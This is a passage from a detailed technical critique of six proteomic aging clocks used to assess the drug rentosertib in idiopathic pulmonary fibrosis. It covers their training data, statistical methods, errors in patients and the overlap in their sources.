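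death rate at age a = A × e^(B × a)

A sets the overall level of the death rate, and B sets how steeply it climbs with age. The death rate takes the same time to double at every age. Each death rate is therefore normal at exactly one age, so the curve can easily be used to convert a death rate into an age.

PAC uses two Gompertz models to estimate a person's risk of death. One uses the 128 proteins and calendar age, and the other uses calendar age alone. A person's PAC age is the calendar age at which the age-only model gives the same risk as the protein model gives for that person.

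#### A worked conversion

The slope of the conversion curve can be estimated from the test set, where the death rate was 1.104 times as high for each extra year of PAC age among people of the same calendar age. If death rates rise by a factor of 1.104 per year, they double every seven years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.104 = 7.0). Suppose also that 1% of 65-year-olds die within a year, a round number chosen for the example. The conversion table then looks like this:

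| Age | Deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 58 | 0.5% |
| 65 | 1% |
| 72 | 2% |
| 79 | 4% |

For example, a 65-year-old patient might have unusual levels of two proteins. Protein P has a weight of 0.6 and is one unit above the level at which a 65-year-old would have the normal 1% risk. Protein Q has a weight of −0.3, so more of it goes with lower risk, and it is one unit below its corresponding level.

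1. The proteins change the score by 0.6 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.9.
2. The patient's death rate is e^0.9 = 2.46 times normal, or 2.46% per year.
3. On the curve, one year of age adds ln 1.104 = 0.099 to the score, so 0.9 is worth 0.9 ÷ 0.099 = 9.1 years.
4. The predicted age is 65 + 9.1 = 74.1.

If a drug then lowers protein P by half a unit, the score falls by 0.3, the estimated death rate falls to 1.82% and the predicted age falls to 71.1. A three-year drop on this clock therefore corresponds to a 26% lower estimated death rate. The patient's real risk may not have fallen by that much, because the weights only describe which proteins were associated with subsequent death among untreated volunteers.

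Median survival of three to four years in IPF means that roughly 20% of patients die each year, which is 20 times the normal rate in the table. By the same arithmetic, a 20-fold risk adds ln 20 ÷ 0.099, or about 30 years, so a mortality clock that estimated the risk correctly would give a 65-year-old with IPF an age of about 95. PAC may well give a lower age, because the general population it was fitted to includes very few such patients.

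In the training set, the average PAC age was 53.4, which is 3.4 years below the average calendar age, and the gap was about the same in the test set. The good health of study volunteers shouldn't explain this gap, because the conversion table comes from the same volunteers and their good health should cancel out.

The likelier cause is the way risk is distributed. Suppose three of four people of the same age have half the average death rate for that age, and the fourth has 2.5 times the average, so that their mean death rate equals the average. If the death rate doubles with every seven years of age, the first three each come out seven years younger than they are and the fourth comes out 9.3 years older. The group's average is then 2.9 years too young. Real populations also have many people at fairly low risk and a few at very high risk, so an age gap of zero on PAC is slightly worse than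 average.

#### How well PAC predicts death and disease

Of the 15,906 people in the test set, 1,731 died. Each extra year of PAC was associated with a 1.104-fold higher risk of death, which fell only to 1.097-fold after adjusting for smoking, weight, deprivation, education and a list of existing diseases. PAC was also better at predicting which of two people would die sooner than calendar age or BioAge and PhenoAge, two older clocks that use routine blood tests. For dementia, it was no better than calendar age, within the margin of error.

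These are good results, but all of them come from UK Biobank. Kuo and colleagues say PAC has had no external validation because other large cohorts measured proteins with a different technology, whose results cannot be used in a formula built on Olink data. ProtAge did less well outside Britain, and there is no particular reason to expect PAC to avoid a similar drop.

PAC also seems to be closely tied to the lungs. Of the measures compared, it had the strongest links with later pneumonia, lung cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, whereas PhenoAge had stronger links with diabetes and BioAge with stroke. An unusually large number of the proteins associated with a high PAC age come from genes whose activity is distinctive in particular tissues, above all in lung and fat. In a trial of a lung drug, PAC could therefore respond strongly to the state of one organ.

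Each extra year on PAC is associated with about 10% higher mortality, close to the 11% implied for ProtAge. Mörseburg, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Genetic determinants of proteomic aging*, found 13% for another UK Biobank protein clock. A year doesn't mean the same thing on every clock, though, because age gaps vary more on PAC than on ProtAge. Judging by the correlations with calendar age, their standard deviation is roughly seven years on PAC and three on ProtAge. A three-year fall would move an average person to about the healthiest sixth of people on ProtAge, but less than half as far on PAC.

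These clocks can be strongly associated with an outcome and still add little to what doctors can already predict. *Associations of proteomic age clocks with lifestyle risk factors, incident chronic diseases* reports that adding proteomic age to a prediction of death produced a small but statistically significant improvement.

### ipfP3GPT and its borrowed name

Galkin and colleagues describe two separate models, an aging clock and a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. The name ipfP3GPT properly belongs to the transformer (written ipf-P3GPT in their paper), which generates lists of genes whose activity rises or falls in a given disease or age group. They call the clock only a "pathway-aware proteomic aging clock". A clearer name is the Galkin clock, which a referee used in Nature Biotechnology's peer review file.

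The gene-activity model isn't used to calculate anyone's predicted age. Galkin and colleagues used it to generate one list of genes for IPF and another for normal lung aging. By their count, only 15 genes were on both lists, and about half of those changed in opposite directions. They concluded that IPF disrupts normal aging and doesn't just speed it up. That would matter to anyone using an aging clock in IPF, but the evidence is weak. The lists come from a model, not from measurements in patients. The main collagen gene, COL1A1, also becomes less active in IPF in these lists, but in the paper's discussion they describe it as becoming more active, as one would expect in a disease that fills the lungs with collagen.

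#### How the clock works

The clock is a deep neural network. Its three layers reduce 2,923 protein levels to 512 numbers, then 256, then 128. Each number in a layer is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before, with negative results generally set to zero. One branch of the network uses the final 128 numbers to compute an age. Another uses them to compute four scores, for inflammation, oxidative stress, TGF-β signaling and the remodeling of the material between cells, all of which matter in IPF.

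The network was trained to predict both the ages and the four scores. The score branch does not feed into the age branch, but it affects the predicted age indirectly because the 128 shared numbers have to retain information about the four processes as well as about age. Galkin and colleagues accept that this design makes the clock somewhat less accurate and consider it worthwhile for research on fibrosis. The design has advantages and drawbacks for judging whether an IPF drug slows aging, since it makes the clock more likely to respond to changes in the fibrosis itself.

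The three condensing layers contain about 1.7 million weights, or 30 for every person in the data. A network that large can easily memorize its training examples, so the team took several standard precautions, such as randomly switching off a fifth of the units during training and stopping when performance on other data no longer improved. They tested the clock by dividing the data into five parts, training on four and predicting ages in the fifth, and repeating this until every part had been predicted once (five-fold cross-validation). The average error was 2.68 years and R² was 0.84.

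Galkin and colleagues compare this with an R² of 0.94 for ProtAge, but 0.94 is ProtAge's correlation. Its R² on the British test set was 0.88, so their own clock is closer to ProtAge than their comparison suggests. They also say they couldn't run the two clocks side by side because ProtAge's weights were not public. Proteoclock now includes ProtAge, so the rentosertib team must have since obtained the original or trained their own version. If they trained their own, the results from China and Finland apply to that version only indirectly.

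#### Errors by age

The clock's errors depend on age. On average, its estimates were 2.25 years too high for people in their fifties, almost exactly right for people in their sixties, and 4.07 years too low for people in their eighties. The average size of the error in the oldest group was almost the same, 4.08 years, so the clock underestimated nearly everyone in that group. Many clocks overestimate younger people's ages and underestimate older people's, because when a person's age can't be determined exactly from their proteins, the safest guess is nearer the middle of the training group.

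The participants' ages are harder to explain. Galkin and colleagues report that participants were 50 to 85 years old and that 54% were 70 or over. But UK Biobank took its main blood samples when participants were between 39 and 71, with an average age of 57. Some volunteers gave blood again years later, but far too few to account for 30,000 people over 70.

The most likely explanation is that the team used people's ages at some later date instead of their ages when they gave blood. This is an inference from the published age ranges, but it fits the average age in the paper, about 69 or 70, which is roughly a dozen years above the true average at the time of the main blood samples. A clock trained on such data would make everyone look about a dozen years too old. It would still have a high R², because everyone's age would have shifted by a similar amount. The error could also help explain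 why a referee singled out this clock for its large errors in the trial's patients. Like the bias by age, it should largely cancel out in changes from baseline.

#### The test on COVID-19 patients

Galkin and colleagues tested whether the clock responds to illness by applying it to 84 people from an earlier COVID-19 study, some healthy and others with moderate or severe infections. They chose COVID-19 because severe cases often lead to lung scarring and because they could find no suitable public data from people with IPF. The groups differed in age, so the team used a regression to separate the effect of severity from that of age. Patients with severe COVID-19 had predicted ages 2.77 years higher than those of healthy people (p = 0.026).

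The result is suggestive at best. A strict correction for making two comparisons, moderate and severe cases each against healthy people, would double the p-value to 0.052. The study used a smaller Olink panel that included about half of the clock's proteins. The team filled in the missing proteins with average values, so those proteins could not contribute to the difference between patients. It was also unknown which patients had scarring.

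Even if the difference is real, it may have nothing to do with aging. Severe COVID-19 causes intense inflammation within days, and inflammation is one of the four processes that the network was trained to track. An age estimate that rises by almost three years during an acute infection will presumably fall when the patient recovers, and that fall would not mean that aging had slowed.

Galkin and colleagues did not test whether their clock's age gap predicts later disease or death, although UK Biobank has the records to do so, so the clock has much less support than ProtAge or PAC. They planned to validate it on patients from the rentosertib trial, which had already finished when they submitted the paper in January 2025. In the later analysis, Insilico used the clock to judge the drug. A fall in treated patients' predicted ages is evidence for the drug only if the clock is already known to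 work in IPF. The same fall can't also validate the clock unless the drug is already known to slow aging.

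## Two clock families built from organ-specific proteins: OrganAge and PAOPAC

The other three clocks in proteoclock come from two research groups that set out to measure the age of each organ separately. Organs release proteins into the blood, and some of these come mainly from a single organ. A formula that uses only proteins that come mainly from the lungs should therefore give an age that depends mostly on the lungs.

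Goeminne, Vladimirova and colleagues, led by Vadim Gladyshev of Harvard, built OrganAge (*Cell Metabolism*, 2024). It supplied two of the six clocks, one trained on calendar age and the other on deaths. Besides its organ-specific models, OrganAge has models that use proteins from the whole body, and the rentosertib team may have used only these. PAOPAC, from Jing-Dong Jackie Han's group at Peking University, supplied one clock.

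### Assigning proteins to organs

OrganAge follows a method from *Organ aging signatures in the plasma proteome track health and disease* (Oh, Rutledge and colleagues, 2023). The method starts from GTEx (Genotype-Tissue Expression), a public collection of RNA measurements from many human tissues. Cells copy a gene into RNA before building its protein, so a tissue with a lot of a gene's RNA is probably making that protein. The method assigns a protein to an organ if its gene's RNA level is at least four times as high there as in any other organ. For example, if the level is 80 in the lungs and 15 in the next-highest organ, the ratio is 5.3 and the protein counts as a lung protein. If the next-highest organ has 40, the ratio is 2 and the protein isn't assigned to any organ.

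*Genomic Perspective on Heterogeneity of Organs and Body Aging* (Salimi, Raftery and Ferrucci, 2026) reports that 856 of the 4,778 proteins Oh and colleagues started with passed this test. *Social disadvantage accelerates aging*, which used the resulting clocks, lists 202 proteins for the brain, 173 for the immune system and 113 for the liver, but only 12 for the kidneys, 10 for the heart and 9 for the lungs. In a clock with nine proteins, one bad measurement or a drug's incidental effect on one protein can noticeably change the result.

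Among 5,676 adults, Oh and colleagues found that nearly 20% had one organ that looked much older than expected, and 1.7% had several. An old-looking organ was associated with a 20–50% higher risk of death, and people with old-looking hearts had a 250% higher risk of heart failure.

#### Where the assignment can fail

The fourfold rule compares concentrations of RNA, not total amounts. Suppose a gene's RNA is five times as concentrated in the pituitary gland as in the liver. The rule assigns the protein to the pituitary, for which OrganAge has a model. But the pituitary weighs about half a gram and the liver about 1,500 grams, so the liver contains about 600 times as much of this RNA and could easily supply nearly all of the protein in the blood.

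RNA is also an imperfect guide to how much protein a tissue contains. *Proteomic aging atlas identifies senoproteins as drivers of vascular and systemic senescence* reports that Ding and colleagues found widespread mismatches between RNA and protein levels in a study of 13 kinds of human tissue across five decades of life.

Even when a protein comes from one organ, its level in the blood can depend on another. The heart releases NT-proBNP, which doctors measure to diagnose heart failure, but the kidneys help to clear it. Failing kidneys can therefore make a clock overestimate the heart's age. Salimi and colleagues object that a disease in one organ may also result from a protein change in another. Low levels of Klotho in the kidneys, for example, have been linked to thickened heart muscle and Alzheimer's disease. They also suspect that organ clocks partly reflect common illnesses, since people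 whose kidneys looked older on Oh and colleagues' clocks were more likely to have diabetes and high blood pressure.

IPF makes the labels even less reliable. GTEx was not designed to describe scarred lungs, and scarring changes which genes lung cells express. In these patients, a protein that normally comes from the arteries may come largely from the lungs.

### Elastic net regression

Goeminne and colleagues fitted their formulas by elastic net regression. For the chronological version this means a weighted sum of protein levels, with the weights chosen to make the following total as small as possible:

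average squared error + λ × [α × (sum of |b|) + (1 − α) × (sum of b²)]

Each b is the weight on one protein. The number λ sets how heavily the fitting penalizes large weights, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the mix of two penalties, L1 and L2. L1, the LASSO penalty used in PAC, adds up the absolute values of the weights and removes unhelpful proteins. L2 adds up the squares of the weights, which shrinks large weights but rarely removes a protein.

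Combining the L1 and L2 penalties is useful because many blood proteins rise and fall together. Suppose two proteins move in perfect step, and a one-unit rise in both should add four years to the predicted age. Weights of 4 and 0 fit the data as well as weights of 2 and 2, and the L1 penalty is 4 in both cases. The L2 penalty is 16 for the first pair and 8 for the second, so elastic net divides the weight evenly.

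Sharing the weight makes the clock less noisy. If each protein's measurement has an independent random error of 0.2 units, the error in predicted age is 0.8 years with weights of 4 and 0, but only 0.57 years with weights of 2 and 2. However, the weights are hard to interpret. A protein can get a substantial weight just because it is correlated with others that matter, so a drug that changes this protein alone will change the predicted age for no good biological reason.

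Elastic net kept 2,246 of 2,920 proteins in the whole-body chronological formula of a first version of OrganAge, while the methods behind ProtAge and PAC kept 204 and 128. Almost any broad change in a patient's blood proteins will therefore have at least a small effect on the OrganAge formula's result.

Because OrganAge is a weighted sum, it also avoids the problem that a constant difference between serum and plasma causes for ProtAge's decision trees.

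### Two versions, for age and for death

OrganAge uses the same UK Biobank data as several of the other clocks. *Biological aging and generational shifts in early-onset cancer risk*, a study that applied the published models, describes how the OrganAge team trained them. The team started with 53,014 participants who had protein data and removed those with too many missing values, which left 44,952 participants and 2,916 proteins. It filled the remaining gaps with estimates from similar data and used fivefold cross-validation.

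The mortality version keeps the two penalties but replaces the squared error with the Cox calculation that PAC uses. Unlike PAC, it doesn't take calendar age as an input, so a drug can in principle change the whole reading.

The direct output is the logarithm of a relative death rate, which users can convert into years with a Gompertz curve, as in PAC. ClawBio's *Proteomics Clock*, a software tool that runs the models, uses a slope of 0.0898 for the curve, so the death rate doubles every 7.7 years of age.

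The first version of the models shows how much the choice of target matters. The team trained it on 42,412 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 10,603 others:

| | Chronological version | Mortality version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to predict | Calendar age | Time to death |
| Fitting method | Elastic net linear regression | Elastic net Cox regression |
| Direct output | Years | Logarithm of relative death rate |
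| Correlation with calendar age | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Death rate for a score one standard deviation higher | 1.35 times | 2.27 times |

These results are for the whole-body models in the test group, with death rates adjusted for age and sex. The chronological version is about as accurate as ProtAge on the same kind of data. The mortality version predicts death much better, though it is much less accurate at predicting age.

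As with ProtAge and PAC, a year means something different on each version. Two people whose mortality scores differ by one standard deviation have a 2.27-fold difference in death rate, which is equivalent to about nine years on the Gompertz curve (ln 2.27 ÷ 0.0898 = 9.1). On the chronological version, one standard deviation is only about three years, judging by its correlation with age. If a treatment moves patients by the same number of standard deviations on both clocks, the mortality version will show about three times as many years of improvement.

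#### What the mortality version may be detecting

After adjusting for age and sex, the team found that higher levels of 892 proteins were associated with a higher risk of death, while higher levels of only 27 were associated with a lower risk. The split was less extreme for calendar age, with 1,664 proteins rising with age and 665 falling.

Proteins that cells normally secrete were especially likely to rise with age, but they were no more likely than proteins from inside cells to be associated with death. Many proteins from inside cells barely change with age, but unusual amounts of them in the blood are a bad sign. The team thinks this is because dying cells release their contents into the blood.

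If this is right, the mortality version partly measures current tissue damage, so a drug that stops lung cells from dying could lower the reading within weeks.

### What OrganAge found about disease

In their abstract, Goeminne and colleagues conclude that faster aging of an organ leads to disease in that organ, and that age-related chronic diseases "epitomize" accelerated aging of organs and systems. The associations behind this conclusion are often strong. In the first version, a high reading on the lung mortality clock predicted chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) better than it predicted death, even though the team had trained it on deaths. The lung clock also separated smokers from people who had never smoked better than any other organ clock. The brain clock was the only organ clock to predict dementia after the team accounted for the whole-body reading.

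These results show that the organ labels are informative, but they don't show that organ aging comes before disease. COPD often develops for years before a doctor diagnoses it. During that time, damaged lungs could release unusual proteins that raise the lung clock's reading. The high reading would then look like a cause of COPD because UK Biobank recorded the diagnosis later.

In the team's data, people taking metformin for diabetes or simvastatin for high cholesterol had higher predicted ages, while people taking glucosamine had lower ones. The team sensibly attributed the higher ages to the illnesses being treated, and suggested that supplement users tend to be wealthier and healthier. But the abstract states that specific diets, lifestyles, professions and medications influence how fast organs age. Observational data can't establish that, and a randomized trial like rentosertib's is a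 much better way to find out whether a drug changes a clock's reading.

Organ clocks don't always link a disease to the organ where it occurs. When *Biological aging and generational shifts in early-onset cancer risk* applied OrganAge to cancers diagnosed by age 55, it linked lung cancer with an older-looking immune system and colorectal cancer with older-looking fat tissue. The paper offers plausible explanations, such as chronic inflammation of the airways, but calls these findings exploratory. Many of the people studied had also been in OrganAge's training data, which can make a clock seem to perform better than it does.

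Two smaller tests are more relevant to lung disease. In one, the team compared about 300 people who had COVID-19 with 78 who did not. The lung mortality clock clearly separated the two groups but was no higher in severe cases than in mild ones. A few days of infection was evidently enough to raise its reading. The whole-body clock rose with severity but did not distinguish infected people from the rest. The other test looked at people with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that usually involves the lungs. Their immune and intestine clocks read high but their lung clock did not, so a lung clock can't be relied on to detect every lung disease.

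#### Tests outside UK Biobank and over time

The main outside test used 921 Americans in the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis, a long-running heart study. That study measured proteins with SomaScan, a competitor to Olink that covers only some of the same proteins. Only about a quarter of the inputs to the first whole-body chronological model were available, and about a third of those to the mortality model. At the first visit, the two models' correlations with calendar age were 0.57 and 0.41, respectively. It is encouraging that the models worked at all with so many inputs missing, but this is a poor test of how accurate they would be on Olink data from another country.

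Related clocks have been tested more thoroughly. *Organ-specific proteomic aging clocks predict disease and longevity across diverse populations* combined the organ approach with the algorithm behind ProtAge and trained its models on 30,536 UK Biobank participants. In British test data, the correlation with calendar age was 0.94 for the whole-body clock and 0.78 for the brain clock. Patterns were similar in Chinese and American cohorts. Here too, some organs had very few useful proteins, with counts ranging from 5 for the heart to 76 for the immune system. The results support the general approach in Chinese patients, but they don't test OrganAge's own weights.

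Organ clocks also need to outperform simpler measurements. In a cohort of 861 older Scots, 444 of whom died over 16 years, *Multimodal Ageing Biomarkers and Plasma Proteomic Signatures Associated With All‐Cause Mortality* found that the liver, immune and heart clocks predicted death best among the organ clocks, with risk rising 1.38- to 1.43-fold per standard deviation. Poor lung function, poor cognition, smaller brain volume and a methylation clock had somewhat stronger associations, from 1.44 to 1.62, though the differences are small at the lower end. These results give no reason to prefer an organ clock to a breathing test for predicting death.

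A 12-week trial depends on how readings change within a person, and much less is known about that. For the first version, the team followed 1,006 UK Biobank participants through three blood samples and found that the whole-body mortality reading rose in 97% of them, as an aging clock's reading should. But the samples were years apart, and UK Biobank had picked only 106 of these people at random, choosing most of the others because they had diseases of interest to its pharmaceutical partners. *Longitudinal dynamics of organ-specific proteomic aging clocks over a decade of midlife*, a ten-year study of 1,250 adults by Neirynck, Chirinos and colleagues, describes the behavior of organ clocks over time as largely unexplored.

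### PAOPAC's use of protein data

PAOPAC stands for Proteome-Aware Organ Proxy Proteome Aging Clock. In the April 2026 preprint *Proteome-aware organ proxy aging clocks*, Xu, Chen and colleagues argue that earlier organ clocks may have misidentified some proteins because they relied on RNA from bulk tissue. Bulk tissue is a ground-up sample that mixes all of an organ's cell types and any blood in it. PAOPAC uses measurements of the proteins in each organ, as well as gene-activity data, to select the blood proteins that serve as markers of that organ.

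The protein data should remove some errors. If a gene has a lot of RNA in the lungs but the lungs contain hardly any of its protein, the RNA-based label looks doubtful. But protein data can also create errors, because a protein found in an organ may have arrived through the blood. The liver makes albumin, for example, but albumin is present in nearly every tissue. The OrganAge team deliberately used RNA for this reason, since RNA shows where a protein is made. Using both kinds of evidence is sensible because their weaknesses are different, but testing whether it produces a better clock requires comparing the two sets of markers on the same people.

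The preprint's abstract reports no such comparison. It also gives no training cohort, fitting algorithm or measure of accuracy, such as a correlation with calendar age. UK Biobank is the most likely source of the training data because it is large and has many disease records, but that is a guess. Even without counting PAOPAC, five of the rentosertib study's six clocks come from UK Biobank. The research groups also overlap, since Austin Argentieri led the work on ProtAge and co-authored the OrganAge paper.

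According to the abstract, lower PAOPAC ages were associated with better physiological measurements in two outside data sets, and most diseases were associated with higher ages. The first result is encouraging for a clock meant to detect improvement, although it is hard to know how encouraging without the size of the effect. The second suggests that the clock is sensitive to poor health in general, and so probably to successful treatment of many diseases.

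PAOPAC therefore has the least public evidence behind it of the six clocks. It was presumably one of the clocks that Zhavoronkov told the *Nature* referees were still under review. The rentosertib team applied it to patients before other researchers could examine it, and preprints are not peer reviewed.

### Whole-body or single-organ readings

The published correspondence between the rentosertib team and the referees doesn't specify whether the team used whole-body or single-organ outputs from either family. The choice is a wide one. *Biological aging and generational shifts in early-onset cancer risk* lists 18 organ models for OrganAge and three broader ones:

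- The organismal model uses proteins that are not specific to one organ.
- The multi-organ model uses the organ-specific proteins from all organs together.
- The conventional model uses every available protein and ignores the organ labels.

Salimi and colleagues count only eight organ models because the OrganAge team kept those with at least a modest correlation with calendar age. The weights for the other models are also public, so researchers can run them.

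The number of statistical tests is strong evidence that the rentosertib paper used only one reading per clock. A referee counted 54 main comparisons, which is six clocks times three treated arms times three visits after baseline. Including all eight of OrganAge's retained organ models in both versions would have required 144 comparisons for those models alone. Zhavoronkov describes another 54 tests, with the same structure, of whether body mass index affected the changes.

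The single reading was most likely the conventional whole-body one, the standard choice for comparison with ProtAge and PAC, which also give one age for the whole body. But this is an inference, and one reading per clock would also fit the organismal model, an average across organs or even the lung model alone.

If the team used the conventional model, the fourfold rule played no part in OrganAge's results for the trial. Its two clocks were then whole-body clocks, and doubts about which organ makes which protein don't affect them. If the team used the lung model, the readings would depend on a small number of proteins from the organ that the drug was treating.

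There is even less information about PAOPAC. The abstract describes organ markers and a "multi-organ" approach but doesn't mention a whole-body model, so the single PAOPAC reading may combine several organ ages.

Missing proteins would affect a single-organ reading more than one from the conventional model. OrganAge was trained on 2,916 proteins and the trial analysis had 2,841, so at least 75 inputs were unavailable. ClawBio sets the weights of missing proteins to zero, so any effect the drug has on them doesn't count toward the predicted age. The conventional model should lose little because it has thousands of inputs, many of them overlapping, but a heart or lung model with fewer than a dozen could lose much of its information.

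Researchers with access to the trial's protein data could settle much of this by running OrganAge's organ models separately, since their weights are public. The most useful comparison would be between the lung clock and clocks for organs that IPF affects less, such as the brain.

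## Checking the clocks on these patients before treatment

The team had baseline samples and exact ages for the 42 patients, so it could compare predicted ages with real ones before treatment. A referee's report, which Zhavoronkov answered point by point, put the typical error in the draft sent to *Nature* at 5.4 to 16.2 years, depending on the clock. The referee singled out the Galkin clock (ipfP3GPT) for its large errors, so the 16.2-year figure is presumably for that clock. Another referee objected that the clocks correlated poorly with calendar age in these patients, which undermined confidence in using them to detect a reversal of aging.

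### What an error of 16 years can mean

The figures are root-mean-square errors (RMSE). To compute one, subtract each patient's calendar age from the predicted age, square the differences, average the squares and take the square root. Two invented clocks, applied to the same four patients, show what this number can hide:

| Calendar age | Clock X | Error of X | Clock Y | Error of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
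| 60 | 70 | +10 | 70 | +10 |
| 65 | 75 | +10 | 55 | −10 |
| 70 | 80 | +10 | 60 | −10 |
| 75 | 85 | +10 | 85 | +10 |

Every squared error is 100, so both clocks have an RMSE of 10 years. But X tracks age perfectly, with a correlation of 1, and anyone who knows about its constant offset can subtract 10 and get the right answer. Y is right on average, but its errors differ from patient to patient, its correlation with age is only 0.49, and no single correction will repair it. In general:

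RMSE² = (average error)² + (standard deviation of the errors)²

The Galkin clock's error of 16.2 years may combine a constant offset with scatter. If the offset is about 12 years, as the ages in the clock's training data suggest, the scatter is about 11 years (√(16.2² − 12²)). If the scatter is instead between three and four years, as in UK Biobank, the offset must be almost 16 years. The referee's figure is consistent with both.

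The RMSE at the other end of the range was 5.4 years. As a crude benchmark, if the patients' ages had a standard deviation of 7 years, ignoring the blood tests and guessing the average age, 67.1, for every patient would give an RMSE of 7 years. An RMSE of 5.4 would be better than that, but not by much. It may belong to ProtAge, which Zhavoronkov named as an example of a clock whose results were closer to what the team had expected. If so, ProtAge was about as accurate in these patients as in its Chinese test group, where the typical error was about five years.

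Some of the drop in correlation probably also comes from the patients being closer in age than the Chinese volunteers, since IPF mostly affects people over 60. A narrower age range lowers the correlation even if the clock's errors stay the same size. In the Chinese test group of Argentieri and colleagues, ages had a standard deviation of 12 years, and errors of about 5 years gave a correlation of 0.92. If the standard deviation were 6 years, the same errors would give a correlation of about 0.77. With only 42 patients, a true correlation of 0.77 could easily be measured as 0.6 or 0.87.

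### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

A constant offset like clock X's cancels in the trial's main results, which are changes from baseline. Subtracting one reading from another increases random error, because both readings contain some. If the random error in each reading has a standard deviation of 3 years, the error in the difference has a standard deviation of 4.2 years (3 × √2). Averaging over the patients in an arm reduces this error, but the arms had only 9 or 11 patients each.

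The effect of the disease cancels like any other offset while the disease stays the same, but not if treatment improves the lungs.

A baseline check is a limited guide to whether a clock can measure change. A clock with a large RMSE may be usable if nearly all of the error is a constant offset, and the disease may still affect the readings of a clock that tracks age well at baseline.

### The defense of the mortality clocks

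Zhavoronkov replied that the poor correlation between mortality clocks and calendar age was expected, because such clocks should read high in a disease with a median survival of three to four years. He added that the chronological clocks had correlated much better with age.

The reply is reasonable, but high readings alone don't explain a poor correlation. Clock X reads 10 years too high for everyone and still has a correlation of 1. For the correlation to fall, the disease has to add many more years to some patients' readings than to others', largely regardless of their ages. That is plausible, because the trial accepted anyone whose forced vital capacity (FVC) was at least 40% of normal, so some patients could be much sicker than others. The team could check by testing whether patients with worse lung function had larger age gaps at baseline, but the published correspondence reports no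 such test. PAC's poor correlation is a little odder, since calendar age is one of its inputs and raises its readings regardless of protein levels.

The size of the errors also fits the argument poorly. On PAC's scale, a correct estimate of the risk in IPF would add about 30 years, or about 27 if median survival is five years, the upper end of the range in *The role of age-related genes in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. An RMSE is never smaller than the average error, so if the range in the referee's report covers all six clocks, none of them read more than 16.2 years too high on average. An extra 16.2 years corresponds to about five times the normal risk.

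So the mortality clocks may have detected that these patients were ill but underestimated how ill they were. This could be because IPF was scarce in the training data, and because the trial took only stable patients, who probably live longer than the average person with the disease. The defense of the mortality clocks also doesn't cover the worst error if it came from the Galkin clock, because Galkin and colleagues trained that clock on calendar age.

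One reviewer at *Nature Biotechnology* thought Zhavoronkov had adequately explained why mortality clocks can diverge from calendar age in sick people. Another called the defense reasonable but saw a deeper problem. This reviewer asked how anyone could be confident that a change reflects aging, and not processes specific to the disease, if the clocks perform so variably in this population. Zhavoronkov conceded that computational evidence alone could not answer this question.

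In the revised paper, he wrote instead that mortality and chronological clocks probably disagree because mortality clocks work less well when disease disturbs many tissues and pathways at once. His original reply had treated the mortality clocks' disagreement with calendar age as correct. Both explanations could be partly true. Following the patients for several years, to see whether those with the highest readings died sooner, would help show which matters more.

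### From British volunteers to Chinese patients

Clocks can fail outside the population they were trained on. Wen (2025) built 11 organ clocks from the proteins of 43,498 UK Biobank participants and lists age bias, sample size and illness in the training data among the factors that affect how well such clocks generalize. The rentosertib trial differed from UK Biobank in several ways.

The difference in country is the least worrying, at least for ProtAge. About 93% of Argentieri and colleagues' UK Biobank participants were white, yet the clock worked well in China, and the distribution of age gaps was similar across ten Chinese regions. This test was fairly demanding because the 3,977 Chinese participants came from a study of heart disease, more than half went on to develop it, and 36% died within 11 to 14 years. PAC and the Galkin clock have no comparable test. *Proteomic organ-specific signatures,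 ageing traits, disease risks and genetic architecture* notes how little evidence there is from non-European populations. It describes new clocks trained on about 4,000 people in China, whose readings were strongly related to calendar age. That shows that blood proteins track age in China too, but not that weights fitted to British data are correct for people there.

The patients were also about ten years older, on average, than the UK Biobank participants. Age estimates usually shift toward the average age of the training group, so these patients should look too young. With an R² of 0.88, ProtAge will typically estimate that someone ten years older than average is only about 8.8 years older, which is about 1.2 years too low.

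Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these six clocks on plasma and serum from the same people, so the effect of using one rather than the other is unknown. It could matter because of platelet-derived growth factor subunit B (PDGFB), a fibrosis marker that Zhavoronkov told the referees is extremely important in the construction of aging clocks. Platelets release PDGFB when blood clots, so its level in serum depends partly on the patient's platelet count and how the blood clotted in the tube. If these stay the same from visit to visit, their effect on a weighted sum cancels out of the change between visits, but it doesn't if a drug or an illness changes the platelet count.

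Illness is probably the largest difference between these patients and UK Biobank's volunteers, who are healthier than most people. The sample that Kuo and colleagues used for PAC was not fully random and had slightly more disease than the whole cohort. In IPF, some proteins may reach levels that hardly any volunteer had. Suppose that a protein ranges from 0 to 2 units among volunteers, and each unit goes with two extra years of age. For a patient with 5 units, a weighted sum continues the same trend and adds 10 years. ProtAge's decision trees have no thresholds above 2 units, so they treat the patient like a volunteer with 2 units and add about 4 years. The two methods give similar results for healthy people but differ by about 6 years for this patient, and nobody has the data to know which is more accurate.

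Missing proteins are a smaller problem. If the 82 proteins absent from the trial analysis were a random selection, ProtAge would lack about 6 of its 204 proteins and PAC about 4 of its 128. The Galkin clock, which uses the whole panel, would lack all 82 and use average values in their place, as it did for missing proteins in the COVID-19 test.

One of the *Nature* referees proposed addressing much of this by collecting baseline samples from people of different ages within the same cohort. If the laboratory had measured serum from healthy Chinese volunteers alongside the patients' samples, the volunteers' age gaps would have shown the combined effect of country, serum and measurement scale. Subtracting that effect from the patients' age gaps would have given a fair estimate of the effect of IPF. Zhavoronkov answered that the team could not collect such samples, that arranging it might take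 years, and that the placebo group and the patients' own baselines were better comparisons. They are better for measuring the drug's effect, but they can't show how much IPF raises a clock's reading.

### Six clocks and one main source of training data

Zhavoronkov presented the agreement of "six methodologically independent clocks" as a strength of the study. Michael Levitt, the Nobel laureate who commented in The Next Web, went further and said that the clocks share neither features (their input proteins) nor training data. The published descriptions contradict him on both points:

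| Clock | Training data | Protein inputs | Known overlap in proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtAge | UK Biobank, 31,808 people | 204 | All are inputs to ipfP3GPT |
| PAC | UK Biobank, 37,115 people | 128, plus calendar age | All are inputs to ipfP3GPT |
| ipfP3GPT | UK Biobank, 55,319 people | 2,923 | Contains the inputs of the other UK Biobank clocks |
| OrganAge, chronological | UK Biobank, 44,952 people | Chosen from 2,916 | All are inputs to ipfP3GPT |
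| OrganAge, mortality | UK Biobank, the same 44,952 people | Chosen from 2,916 | All are inputs to ipfP3GPT |
| PAOPAC | Not named in the abstract | Markers of organs, number not given | Unknown |

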